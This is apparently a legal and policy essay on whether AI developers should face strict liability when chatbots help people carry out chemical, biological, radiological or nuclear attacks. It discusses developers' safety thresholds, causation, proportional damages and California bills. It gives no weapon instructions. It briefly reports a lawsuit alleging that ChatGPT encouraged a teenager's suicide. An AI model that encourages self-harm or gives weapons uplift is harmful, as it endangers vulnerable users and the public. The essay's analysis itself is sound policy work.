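Nobody knows how many people want to carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, and we can't infer the number from past attacks because very different numbers fit the same history. A thousand people who each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success would be expected to carry out one attack, and so would two people who each had a 1 in 2 chance. If a model made everyone succeed, the first group would carry out 1,000 attacks and the second would carry out two. Helping novices could therefore add a great deal of risk if attacks are rare because many people would like to try but lack the ability, but it adds little if hardly anyone wants to try. Even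 a complete list of failed plots would not show which explanation is right, because people who give up at the outset leave no record.

Large numbers of novices also give the developer of a hosted model more chances to intervene. Each person who asks a chatbot for this kind of help leaves a record. Most novices do not know which questions look suspicious, whereas an expert might need only one or two unremarkable answers.

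### How developers separate novices from experts

Developers have built this distinction into their safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they will manage severe risks. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can carry out the whole process for certain biological threats without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model. It would stop developing a Critical model until it had decided what safeguards would be enough.

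OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that people could not have brought about the same outcome with the tools of 2021. The outcome need only be new for a particular type of attacker, so an attack that a professional chemist could always have carried out counts as net new if a beginner can now do it. Someone who thinks that only help to experts matters would have to reject this definition.

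OpenAI's "novice", like the user in Anthropic's lower threshold, has a basic technical background. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High threshold because it is unclear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 1,000 novices tried, the first reading would mean a one in ten chance of a single attack, and the second would mean 1,000 attacks. OpenAI was revising the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but still used it on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, to rate the hacking abilities of its Astra model.

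OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European legal requirements. Its lowest tier covers models that give experts minor help, and the examples include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. The commuter's lawyer would probably quote that example to the jury. The middle tier covers help to novices, and the top tier covers help to experts with new weapons. No tier specifically covers substantial help to an expert who is making a known weapon, so a model that raised ten experts' chances of success from 50% to 60% might stay in the lowest tier unless it also helped novices.

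Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a similar division, with the lower and higher thresholds described earlier. The higher one covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. Anthropic imagines a team that has millions of dollars and recent graduates of leading PhD programmes but still needs one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model reaches the higher threshold if it can replace that specialist. Even at this level, Anthropic treats a lack of expertise as the obstacle to an attack, since the team can buy equipment but may not find a specialist willing to join.

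Help to novices and help to experts call for different protections. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that one of its security standards did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. It reasoned that the danger at its lower threshold comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen if someone finds a general way around the safeguards than if someone steals the weights. For the higher threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers also protect their weights against well-funded attackers. A strict liability rule that covered hosted chatbots but not stolen models would therefore address much of the novice problem but leave out an important part of the expert one.

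Google DeepMind has sorted attackers more by their resources than by their education. In 2025, a model reached its threshold for CBRN weapons if the model's help to people or groups with low to medium resources would add to expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1 of the same scheme. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, its main changes were to start assessing some risks before a model reaches a critical level and to require better security against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. Expected harm is a better measure than the number of novices a model can help because it also accounts for how bad each attack would be, but it is much harder to estimate.

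All these thresholds describe disasters larger than the station attack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's legal framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A developer could therefore follow its framework perfectly and still owe the commuter compensation for the station attack under strict liability for CBRN misuse.

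### The information is already public

One objection is that textbooks, scientific papers and search engines were available before chatbots. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), the best-known version of this objection, argues for judging a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing tools already allow. The paper says that anyone who calls a model dangerous should compare it with those tools, consider the defences already in place, and ask how hard it would be to build new ones. It reviewed earlier research on several kinds of misuse and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added.

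They were right about the test, and researchers have since adopted it. The studies of novices described earlier gave the comparison group internet access, so their results estimate marginal benefit. The objection, like the Section 230 defence, is much stronger when a chatbot repeats a published page than when it works out why one person's attempt went wrong.

Choosing a baseline for comparison is the harder problem. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic, for new weapons, gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example. A fixed date prevents a developer from including its rivals' latest models in the baseline. But Anthropic also allows itself to argue that its own systems add relatively little risk because other companies' models pose the same dangers anyway. It has promised that if it relies on this argument when industry-wide risk is high, it will publish a comparison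 with its competitors and explain its models' benefits. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the risk report.

Suppose three chatbots could each have given the man in the station the help he needed. Removing all three would have prevented the attack, but removing only one would not have, so each developer can truthfully say that its marginal risk was zero. Comparing each model with its competitors can therefore hide a danger that AI created. Anthropic partly recognises this, since it promises to acknowledge significant risk in absolute terms even when its own contribution is small.

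If the objection is right about a particular attack, and the man could have done the same using a library, the commuter loses her case under strict liability just as she would under negligence. Some bills also exclude information that was already public. The developer would have legal fees but owe no damages. Low marginal risk is therefore a better argument against compulsory licensing than against a liability rule, because licensing costs every developer money whether or not the danger is real. It is a more serious problem for liability when the man could have used another company's chatbot instead, because the victims of a real AI danger might then be unable to recover from anyone.

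### Skill and materials are the real barriers

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that information and equipment are not enough to make biological weapons. In the state programmes she examined, much of the important knowledge was tacit and held by teams that had worked together for years. It did not transfer easily to a new laboratory, even with documents and money. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, failed in its attempts at biological weapons even though it had money and trained scientists, far more than a lone novice with a chatbot has.

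Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) raised similar doubts about the AI research itself in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed studies of language models and specialised biological tools, and judged the work to be at an early stage, often speculative and weak in its methods. The available studies suggested that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

Since that review, models have begun to outscore specialists on laboratory troubleshooting exams, although the trial by Hong and colleagues supports the sceptics on how hard it is for a beginner to finish the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's examples also come from a time when a team that lacked a skill had to find someone who had it. A model that looks at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggests what to change can replace some of that person's advice, but not the hands-on practice. OpenAI had this in mind when it defined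 its middle tier, which covers help that resembles talking to a specialist and leads to successful troubleshooting.

A model cannot replace a restricted material in the same way. If only 1 in 200 of the 1,000 novices could obtain what they needed, at most five would succeed however good the chatbot became. Tighter checks by suppliers would lower that limit for users of every model, including models that no American court can reach. This is a strong argument for regulating suppliers. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) makes a general version of it, recommending that regulators look at the whole chain of events leading to a harm and strengthen whatever already limits it, rather than concentrating on AI systems.

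Wang and colleagues also recommend regulating uses and effects, because a general-purpose model has so many uses that rules about the model itself tend to rely on measures such as computing power, which are poor indicators of danger. Liability for CBRN harm targets an effect, so it would conflict with their advice mainly if a statute used computing power to decide which developers it covered.

If skill and materials remain decisive, attacks will stay rare and developers will seldom have to pay. A special rule would then be much less urgent, but it would also burden developers much less, apart from making them needlessly cautious about chemistry. Sceptics and supporters will probably not agree on how large the danger is before an attack happens. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed, a problem Bengio and colleagues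 call an "evidence dilemma". A liability rule reduces the dilemma somewhat because the developer pays only if somebody proves that its model contributed to real harm.

### Experts and governments gain more

A trained scientist can ask better questions than a novice can, notice wrong answers and act on correct ones. Some of the most powerful tools are of little use to beginners. Jonas Sandbrink argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Misuse* (2023) that chatbots could increase the number of people able to cause biological harm, while specialised biological design tools could increase the worst harm skilled people can do. On this view, a policy that concentrates on novices may prevent several small attacks but fail to prevent a catastrophic one.

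The higher thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI reflect this concern more recently. According to its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) added a threshold in March 2025 for substantial help to state programmes with moderate resources, and in May 2026 revised its threshold for new weapons to fit the danger better. OpenAI associates the novice threshold with more frequent attacks using known weapons, and the expert threshold with the possibility of millions of deaths.

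This is a good reason to worry about experts as well as novices, but it does not make the risk from novices smaller. Experts are also easier to deter. A government would have to fear retaliation, and a scientist has a career and a reputation to lose, while a man who expects to die in the attack has neither concern. The argument from numbers would fail only if experts' attacks were so much worse that novices' attacks hardly mattered. That may be true of an engineered pandemic, but it is less likely for chemical weapons, which cannot spread from one victim to the next.

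The strict liability rule that Arnold recommended would apply even if experts turned out to be the main danger, because it does not depend on who the attacker was. A family whose relatives died in an expert's attack would have the same claim as the commuter. But they would find it harder to prove that the model made a difference, because an expert who had an even chance of succeeding without it might well have succeeded anyway.

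The definition of a developer would matter more. Scientists usually train biological design tools with far less computing power than a frontier language model needs, and university groups often publish them for anyone to download. A statute that covered only training runs above 10^26 operations would miss nearly all of these tools. Arnold's broader recommendation would have covered the university groups, but few could pay for a disaster. A legislature worried mainly about experts might prefer to control access to the most dangerous tools before anyone misuses them.

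### The ability will spread anyway

Toner thinks that even if all the worries about novices are justified, it is a mistake to try to keep the ability out of their hands indefinitely. Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but matching what an older model could do gets cheaper. Toner points out that an ability that once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a powerful gaming chip in a laptop within a couple of years. A policy on the most advanced models can focus on a few large companies, but a policy on a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a known weapon, would require monitoring more people every year. She thinks a serious attempt would both fail and threaten freedom.

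Toner proposes using the delay, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare. Once it is clear from the most advanced models what attackers will soon be able to do, governments and companies have limited time to screen orders for dangerous materials, develop vaccines and treatments, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease detection. She offers this list only as a sketch, because she is not a biosecurity specialist. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for novices and known pathogens. She also warns that the buffer may be too short, and that if AI advances very fast, society may fail to avoid a catastrophe.

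Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling who gets AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also blocks beneficial uses. They wanted governments to reduce the harm AI causes at any given level of ability and availability. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (August 2025) argued for AI systems that recognise and respond to attacks, including by spotting malicious DNA designs, because the technology is cheap to copy and spreads so fast. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* compares AI with nuclear weapons. Keeping those weapons from spreading has taken inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because they depend on enriched uranium, which has no equivalent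 for AI models.

Toner thinks the danger remains even if access controls are futile, a point that critics of such controls sometimes miss. She also favours measures that delay the spread, and thinks it valuable that developers keep the most advanced models private and that openly available equivalents arrive months or years later. Strict liability could support such a delay, because a developer that had to pay for misuse of its weights would have a reason not to publish them too soon.

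The delay might not prevent many attacks by itself. Suppose the nine extra attacks in the worked example were spread evenly over ten years, and models without safeguards from developers beyond the reach of US courts caught up after two years. Even a rule that worked perfectly on American companies would then prevent about two of the nine. It would prevent more only if governments used those two years to make the remaining attacks harder, for example by funding vaccines and detection systems. Liability does not make governments do this, and it does not provide the money in advance, because damages go to victims after an attack.

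Of the four objections, this one most weakens the case for strict liability. The case depends heavily on a few companies controlling access, and on victims being able to find one of them and collect. Both conditions fail if the attacker runs an anonymous copy of a foreign model on his own computer. But the objection applies to each ability only once it has spread that far. While only a few hosted models can give a certain kind of help, their developers control access to it, and making them compensate the people they helped to injure does not require the indefinite surveillance that Toner fears. A legislature that accepted her argument could still pass the rule, expecting it to stop working for each ability after some years.

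### The four kinds of weapon

Among biological weapons, the worry about novices applies best to contagious diseases, because a single success could cause a catastrophe. If the 1,000 novices in the worked example act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is already 63% without the model and rises to almost 100% with it. The first success matters far more than the other nine, so a legislature should care about the chance of any attack as well as the average number. Experts and specialised tools are also most worrying for contagious diseases, and society has the most to gain from adapting to them, since better vaccines and earlier detection would help against natural outbreaks too. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so the harm from anthrax attacks adds up more like the harm from chemical ones.

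For chemical weapons, ten similar attacks do roughly ten times the harm of one, so the simple arithmetic is a better guide. Aum Shinrikyo's history also suggests that the obstacles are different. The movement failed with biological weapons, but its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. Its chemists were trained, so the attack does not show what a novice could do. OpenAI gives priority to biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm, and it also uses the results to rate a model's chemical risk. If a model had improved much more in chemistry than in biology, its chemical risk could therefore be rated too low. The case for a separate novice risk is plausible for chemical weapons, and strict liability would suit it because most victims would be identifiable people with ordinary injury claims. Tighter checks on buyers of dangerous chemicals might still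 prevent more attacks than liability would.

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The attacker's main difficulty is getting the material, which hospitals and industrial companies hold under licence, so a better explanation from a chatbot would not help most novices. Security at those sites would matter more than AI developers' liability. OpenAI lists radiological and nuclear weapons among the areas that need more research before it can rate their dangers. Anthropic's 2024 policy, unlike the current one, included all four kinds of weapon, according to the entry *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* in AGORA, a database of AI rules.

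The argument from large numbers fails almost completely for nuclear weapons. OpenAI notes that building one takes extensive expertise, much of it classified, plus fissile material and specialised equipment. If a thousand novices have no chance of getting the material, a model that explains the physics perfectly adds no attacks. Help to a government's weapons programme is a more realistic concern, but victims of a state's nuclear attack would be unlikely to get much from a lawsuit against a software company. A legislature could still include nuclear weapons to avoid a gap in the list, at very little cost to developers, but it couldn't justify doing so by the danger from novices.

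## How could a victim prove that the model made the difference?

Strict liability would spare the commuter from proving that the developer was careless, but she would still have to prove that the model made a difference to the attack. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), a bill much like the one Weil helped design, would make developers liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised", but only for injuries "factually and proximately caused" by an AI system. In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), Lior observes that most scholars of AI liability have avoided causation because it is so hard to decide whether AI caused a given accident. Lior thinks they should address it, because requiring proof of causation helps to keep tort law fair and efficient.

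### The man, the textbook and the search engine

Suppose police search the man's flat and find a chemistry textbook, a long history of web searches and a chatbot account. To apply the but-for test, jurors have to decide whether he would still have injured the commuter if he'd had the textbook and the search engine but not the chatbot.

An event can have several but-for causes. If the man learned basic chemistry from the textbook, found a supplier through the search engine and got past his failures with the chatbot's help, then taking away any of the three might have stopped him. The developer therefore gains nothing by showing that the textbook helped too. (The publisher would owe the commuter nothing, because the strict rule covers only AI developers and nobody could call the publisher careless.)

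The developer would do better to argue that the textbook made the chatbot unnecessary, and its lawyers would show the jury the page with the answer. But causation depends on whether this man would have found the page, understood it and applied it to his own problem without the chatbot. The best evidence would be a dated record showing that he failed repeatedly in March, described the failure to the chatbot in April and succeeded in May. Even that would not be conclusive, because a persistent man might have succeeded without the chatbot. His own testimony could be unreliable, because he might blame the chatbot to get a shorter sentence or boast that he needed no help.

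Rival chatbots make causation harder to prove than textbooks do. If the man would otherwise have got the same help from a competitor's model, the model he used was not a but-for cause. Courts make an exception when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, and they hold both fire-setters responsible. The exception does not fit the station case, because the competitor's model gave the man no answers and so is like a fire that never reached the house. A legislature could solve this by telling jurors to consider whether the harm would have happened if the man had had no AI model at all.

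If the attacker would have solved his problems alone a year later, he would have injured other passengers and almost certainly not the commuter, so the model is still a but-for cause of her injuries. The developer would object that by this reasoning a delayed train is a cause too. Courts do exclude coincidences, and have refused to blame a speeding driver merely because his speed brought him under a tree at the moment it fell. An attack that came a year early is harder to dismiss as a coincidence, because a gas attack is the very danger of helping him. If the chatbot had saved him only an afternoon, a jury might well side with the developer.

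### Turning an increase in risk into a probability

Sometimes no record shows whether the model made the difference, and the commuter has only studies of how much models help people in general. Courts have long faced the same difficulty with toxic substances. A patient may take a drug and develop a disease that other people get without it, and no examination can show whether the drug caused it. Judges therefore often start from studies that compare people who took the drug with people who didn't.

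Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack, and each has a 10% chance of success without a model and a 14% chance with one. Without the model 100 would succeed, and with it 140 do. If everyone who would have succeeded without the model also succeeds with it, then 40 of the 140 successes, or 29%, happened because of the model. Under the same assumption, if the chance of success is p0 without the model and p1 with it, the probability that the model made the difference to a successful attack is (p1 − p0)/p1.

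In a civil case the victim has to show that her claim is more than 50% likely to be true. If the average is her only evidence, she can meet that standard only if the model more than doubles the chance of success. The table shows the outcomes if the victims lost $100 million. Its last column describes an alternative rule, proportional liability, under which a defendant pays a share of the loss equal to the probability that the defendant caused it.

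| Increase in the attacker's chance of success | Probability that the model made the difference | Damages under the ordinary rule | Damages under proportional liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 times | 17% | Nothing | $17 million |
| 1.4 times | 29% | Nothing | $29 million |
| 2 times | 50% | Nothing | $50 million |
| 2.5 times | 60% | $100 million | $60 million |
| 10 times | 90% | $100 million | $90 million |

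In the earlier example of experts and novices, the model multiplied each expert's chance of success by 1.2 and each novice's by 10. If a court relied on these averages alone, only the novices' victims would win.

American courts know the doubling rule well. The first edition of the federal judges' manual on scientific evidence, published in 1994, put the threshold at a relative risk above 2.0. The second edition was more nuanced, according to Tortini, a blog by a lawyer who defends companies. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* lists decisions on the rule, including *Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare* (2001), in which a federal judge in New York excluded an expert's opinion and noted that evidence from group studies is sufficient only if it shows a risk more than twice as high.

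Regulators can act on much less proof. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014) quotes Judge Jack Weinstein, who wrote in the 1980s that an agency may restrict a toxic substance even if it is very unlikely to have caused any harm, whereas a court needs a probability above 50%. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. That uncertainty was a good reason for caution, but it would not prove the commuter's case.

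### Why an average may not fit one attacker

Hong and colleagues estimated that models from mid-2025 made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a single laboratory task. That implies only a 29% chance that the model made the difference, which seems too low for the commuter to win. If a project needed two such tasks and the gains multiplied, the chance would be 49%, rising to 64% with three tasks and 81% with five. The estimate's wide margin of error would make it harder for a jury to rely on, since the range for one task runs from no effect to 62%. An expert witness would also have to explain why a biology trial applied to a chemical attack.

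Even a perfect trial would only measure the model's average effect on a group. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter in the third edition of the judges' manual, distinguishes whether a substance can cause a disease from whether it caused one person's disease, and explains that group studies focus on the first question. An average of 1.4 could mean that the model helped every novice slightly, or that it did nothing for most of them and was decisive for a few. If the record shows that the man was stuck on the kind of problem that the model solves well, he is probably one of those few, and the jury should put the probability well above 29%. If he had a chemistry degree and asked the model only two casual questions, the jury should put the probability below 29%.

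The formula can also understate the model's role. It assumes that the model caused nobody to fail, although chatbots gave participants in the laboratory trial many wrong answers. Suppose 100 people would have succeeded alone, but the model misled 30 of them into failing and helped 70 others succeed who would otherwise have failed. The total is still 140, but 70 of the 140 owe their success to the model, or 50% instead of 29%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, (p1 − p0)/p1 is the lowest probability of the model having made the difference that is consistent with the results.

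The period over which p0 is measured also matters. The manual's epidemiology chapter warns that a doubling of risk is unreliable evidence when exposure brings forward a disease that would have developed anyway. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) disputes this because researchers can calculate the risk within a particular period. The commuter would want p0 measured over a short period. If the man had a 10% chance of ever succeeding alone but only a 2% chance by that spring, and the model raised the spring figure to 14%, the probability that it made the difference to the attack she suffered is 86%.

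The model may also have worsened an attack that would have happened anyway. If the man would have injured 20 people without help but injured 200 with it, and nobody can tell which 20 he would have injured regardless, each victim has a 90% chance of being one of the extra 180. All 200 would therefore recover full damages.

### Paying for a probability

The ordinary rule gives odd results over many cases. If a model multiplied every attacker's chance of success by 1.4 and victims had no better evidence, its developer would never pay, although the model had caused two in every seven successful attacks. If the model multiplied the chance by 2.5, the developer would pay for every successful attack, including the two in five that would have happened anyway.

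Proportional liability corrects both errors. It also makes the developer's expected bill equal the extra harm that its model can be expected to cause. Before any attack, the developer can expect to pay, for each attempt, the chance that the attempt succeeds, p1, multiplied by the share it would owe, (p1 − p0)/p1, which comes to p1 − p0.

Proportional liability is for cases in which nobody knows whether the defendant caused the injury at all. People easily confuse it with dividing damages among several companies, but there the court has already found that every one of them caused the injury. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil explained that most states use joint and several liability in those cases, while others limit each company to its own share.

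US law has two partial precedents. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), which Ramakrishnan cites, women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug, DES, during pregnancy could not tell which company had made the pills. The Supreme Court of California let them recover from manufacturers in proportion to market share. That approach would suit a case in which investigators knew that some AI model had helped an attacker but not which one, although AI models, unlike the pills, are not practically identical. The second precedent is closer to the commuter's problem. Many states let a patient recover part of the loss when a doctor's mistake reduced the chance of survival, even if the patient would probably have died anyway.

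The case against proportional liability for CBRN attacks is mostly practical. Nobody has measured how likely a chemical attack is with and without the model's help. Under the ordinary rule, experts' disagreement about the probability that the model made the difference matters only if their estimates fall on both sides of 50%. Under proportional liability, each percentage point changes the award for a $100 million loss by $1 million. If the model made the attack 1.4 times as likely, a victim would also have to bear 71% of her loss, since the attacker cannot pay the rest. A legislature could give victims full compensation when the probability is above 50% and a proportional share when it is lower, but developers would then pay, on average, for more harm than they caused.

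### Information that was already public

California legislators have twice tried to define the help a model adds beyond what people could find without it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. Both bills listed the disasters that developers must guard against, and both excluded harm from some information that was already public. Neither gave victims a new right to sue, but legislators drafting a liability statute might copy the wording.

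SB 1047 excluded harm from information that was "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than the large models the bill covered (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned explanation of the bill, says the bill therefore "only includes marginal risks". According to the summary, causation is a separate safeguard, and judges would consider whether the attacker could have caused the harm without the developer.

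SB 53 uses different words. It excludes risks from information that the public could already get "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model (a general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots), according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The California Legislature's analysis of the bill shows that legislators added this exception by amendment.

The two exceptions differ from each other and from the but-for test:

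| What the model told the attacker | But-for test | SB 1047 wording | SB 53 wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the first page of a web search would have told him | The victim probably loses | Excluded | Excluded |
| What an obscure thesis said, which he would never have found | The victim can win | Probably not excluded | Excluded if the thesis is public |
| Why his own attempt had failed | The victim can win | Probably not excluded | Probably not excluded |
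| What a smaller company's public chatbot would also have told him | The victim loses if he would have used it | Probably excluded | Not excluded on that ground |

The obscure thesis shows why the "ordinary person" matters. *My takes on SB 1047* points out that a developer could not rely on the exception for information that was public somewhere if an ordinary person could not reasonably have got it. SB 53 has no such limit, so a developer could benefit even if the man would never have found the thesis and the model therefore made the difference.

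SB 53 treats rival chatbots in a way that is better for victims than SB 1047's approach. Under SB 53, a developer cannot cite any other company's foundation model as a public source, whereas under SB 1047 it could have cited a small model outside the bill's definition. A liability statute that combined SB 1047's ordinary-person standard with SB 53's treatment of other models would describe marginal risk better than either bill did. Such a statute might not need an exception, because a victim who cannot show that the model made a difference loses anyway. The main advantage of an exception is that a judge could dismiss a weak case early, without a trial about what the man would have done otherwise.

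### Who has the record?

The commuter's best evidence is a record of the man's conversation with the model, and whether one exists depends on how the developer released the model. The developer of a hosted chatbot can record every question and answer, and the commuter could obtain those records with a court order. An open-weight model would run on the man's own computer. Police might find the model and some saved conversations there, but if he wiped the machine, there may be no evidence that he used a model or of which one he used.

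The argument for liability in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) relies partly on the expectation that AI harms will be traceable to particular systems, "though not perfectly so". Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified copy of one of its open models. But the victims would first have to prove that the terrorists had used that model.

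Ramakrishnan points out that this rewards developers for choosing the riskier kind of release. A company that hosts its model collects evidence that victims can use against it, while a company that publishes the weights does not. He accepts that negligence creates the same incentive, but a jury applying negligence might find the open release itself careless, and he argues that strict liability has no equivalent penalty. His point about evidence is serious, but the difference between the two rules seems smaller than he suggests. If the commuter cannot show that the man used the open model, proving that its release was careless will not help her either, unless the court relaxes the rules on causation.

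SB 1047 would have dealt with part of this problem by requiring developers to take reasonable care to ensure that harm from a model, or from altered copies of it, could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to that model or those copies. The duty would have applied only as far as was reasonably possible, and developers may be able to do little to ensure attribution for models with open weights.

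Developers that host their models could also protect themselves by deleting conversations quickly. A court can tell jurors to assume that destroyed evidence was unfavourable to the company, but usually only if the company should have kept it because it expected a lawsuit. A law that required developers to keep all conversations for years would preserve the commuter's evidence but reduce the privacy of everyone else who uses the chatbot. Keeping only conversations that the developer's filters had flagged as possible help with weapons would be less intrusive, but it would miss those of an attacker whose questions had looked innocent.

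### Does proof of carelessness make causation easier?

Weil argues that causation is harder to prove under negligence, because the victim has to show that a specific missing precaution would have prevented the injury. The commuter would need to prove that the model made the attack possible and also that a careful developer's model would not have. Suppose a jury thinks it 60% likely that the man needed the model, and 70% likely that the developer would have blocked the answers if it had run the test it skipped. If the two are independent, the probability that the lapse caused her injury is 42%, so she loses. She would win under strict liability, because only the 60% matters there.

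Weil argues that the victim cannot avoid this by claiming that the developer should have kept the model off the market. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* states that current law does not treat the decision not to build or deploy a system as a reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. If a court applied that reasoning to a model, the second half of the commuter's problem would disappear, because an unreleased model could not have helped the man.

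Ramakrishnan also thinks that Weil overlooks how courts behave when a defendant's fault is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman received twice the maximum dose of a drug and died of a rare lung disease. Her family could not easily prove that the overdose had killed her, rather than the drug at a normal dose. The federal appeals court held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. When a company fails to warn of a danger, many courts also presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), after a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard or warning sign, the Supreme Court of California required the motel to prove that its carelessness had not caused the deaths.

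Jurors usually decide carelessness and causation together and return a single verdict, so strong evidence on one can make up for weak evidence on the other. Ramakrishnan suggests that a strict liability rule might therefore backfire, because judges who had heard nothing about a developer's carelessness might examine causation more closely and dismiss more cases, though he describes this as speculation. His views may carry some weight with judges. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* names him as one of the lead drafters of the principles on AI liability from the American Law Institute, which also publishes the restatements.

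He is right that Weil's account overstates how rigid negligence law is. But the commuter could not count on leniency. In the World Trade Center case, the judges would not presume that a warning to fertiliser dealers would have stopped determined terrorists. And if the developer took every reasonable precaution, the court would have no fault to justify leniency.

A strict liability statute could include some of this leniency. If the commuter showed that the man used the model and that it gave him weapon-specific help with a step he then completed, the developer would have to prove that the man would have succeeded without it. That seems fair for a hosted chatbot, because the developer has the conversations and its own tests of what novices can do. The developer could probably prove this if the attacker was a professional chemist, but would usually fail if he was a novice who had been stuck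 for months. This presumption would not help victims of an attacker who wiped an open model from his laptop, because they could not prove that he had used it.

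## Would strict liability make developers more careful than negligence does?

Strict liability and negligence both give a developer a reason to prevent attacks, because it may have to pay damages for them. Under negligence, however, it can avoid paying by taking as much care as the court demands. If the court demands exactly the precautions that are worth their cost, a developer that could pay the damages in full will take the same precautions under either rule. The rules lead to different behaviour when courts overlook a precaution the developer could have taken, or when the harm would exceed the developer's assets.

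### Deciding whether to release a model

Economists distinguish how carefully people do a risky activity from how much of it they do, which they call the activity level. Ramakrishnan's example is a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. He drives carefully, but every extra mile puts pedestrians at risk. Few judges would let a jury call the detour negligent. If the law made drivers strictly liable, he would have to weigh the scenery against the danger.

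Weil expects courts to judge AI developers as narrowly as they judge drivers. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He thinks they will ask whether a developer used well-established safety techniques, not whether it should have built the system. In his unpublished 2026 manuscript *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, which Ramakrishnan quotes, he argues that some failures come from behaviour nobody can yet predict or prevent, so a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken and negligence "has no purchase".

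Suppose a developer offers detailed help with chemistry only to laboratories it has vetted, and could earn another $30 million a year by opening the service to everyone. Opening it would create a 1% chance each year of an attack that does $5 billion of harm, even with every precaution a court would require, so the expected harm is $50 million a year. A developer that took those precautions would owe nothing under negligence, so it would open the service. Strict liability would make it pay for the harm, so it would expect to lose $20 million a year by opening the service and would keep the restriction. Keeping the restriction is the better choice unless wider access benefits the public in ways the developer isn't paid for.

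Ramakrishnan replies that negligence is broader than this, because releasing a model despite a large remaining danger can count as developing models carelessly as well as doing too much of an activity. He cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a British case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground. The woman lost because the risk was very small, but Lord Reid wrote that if people could not play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there at all. The Pennsylvania ruling supports the same point, since it held that a company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. California's jury instructions also base negligence only on what a reasonably careful person would have done, and don't mention activity levels.

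He also thinks the comparison with driving fails, because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving but has not accepted that companies may release AI systems whose dangerous behaviour they cannot predict. He found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that such behaviour was impossible to foresee or prevent. When the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged encouragement, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps.

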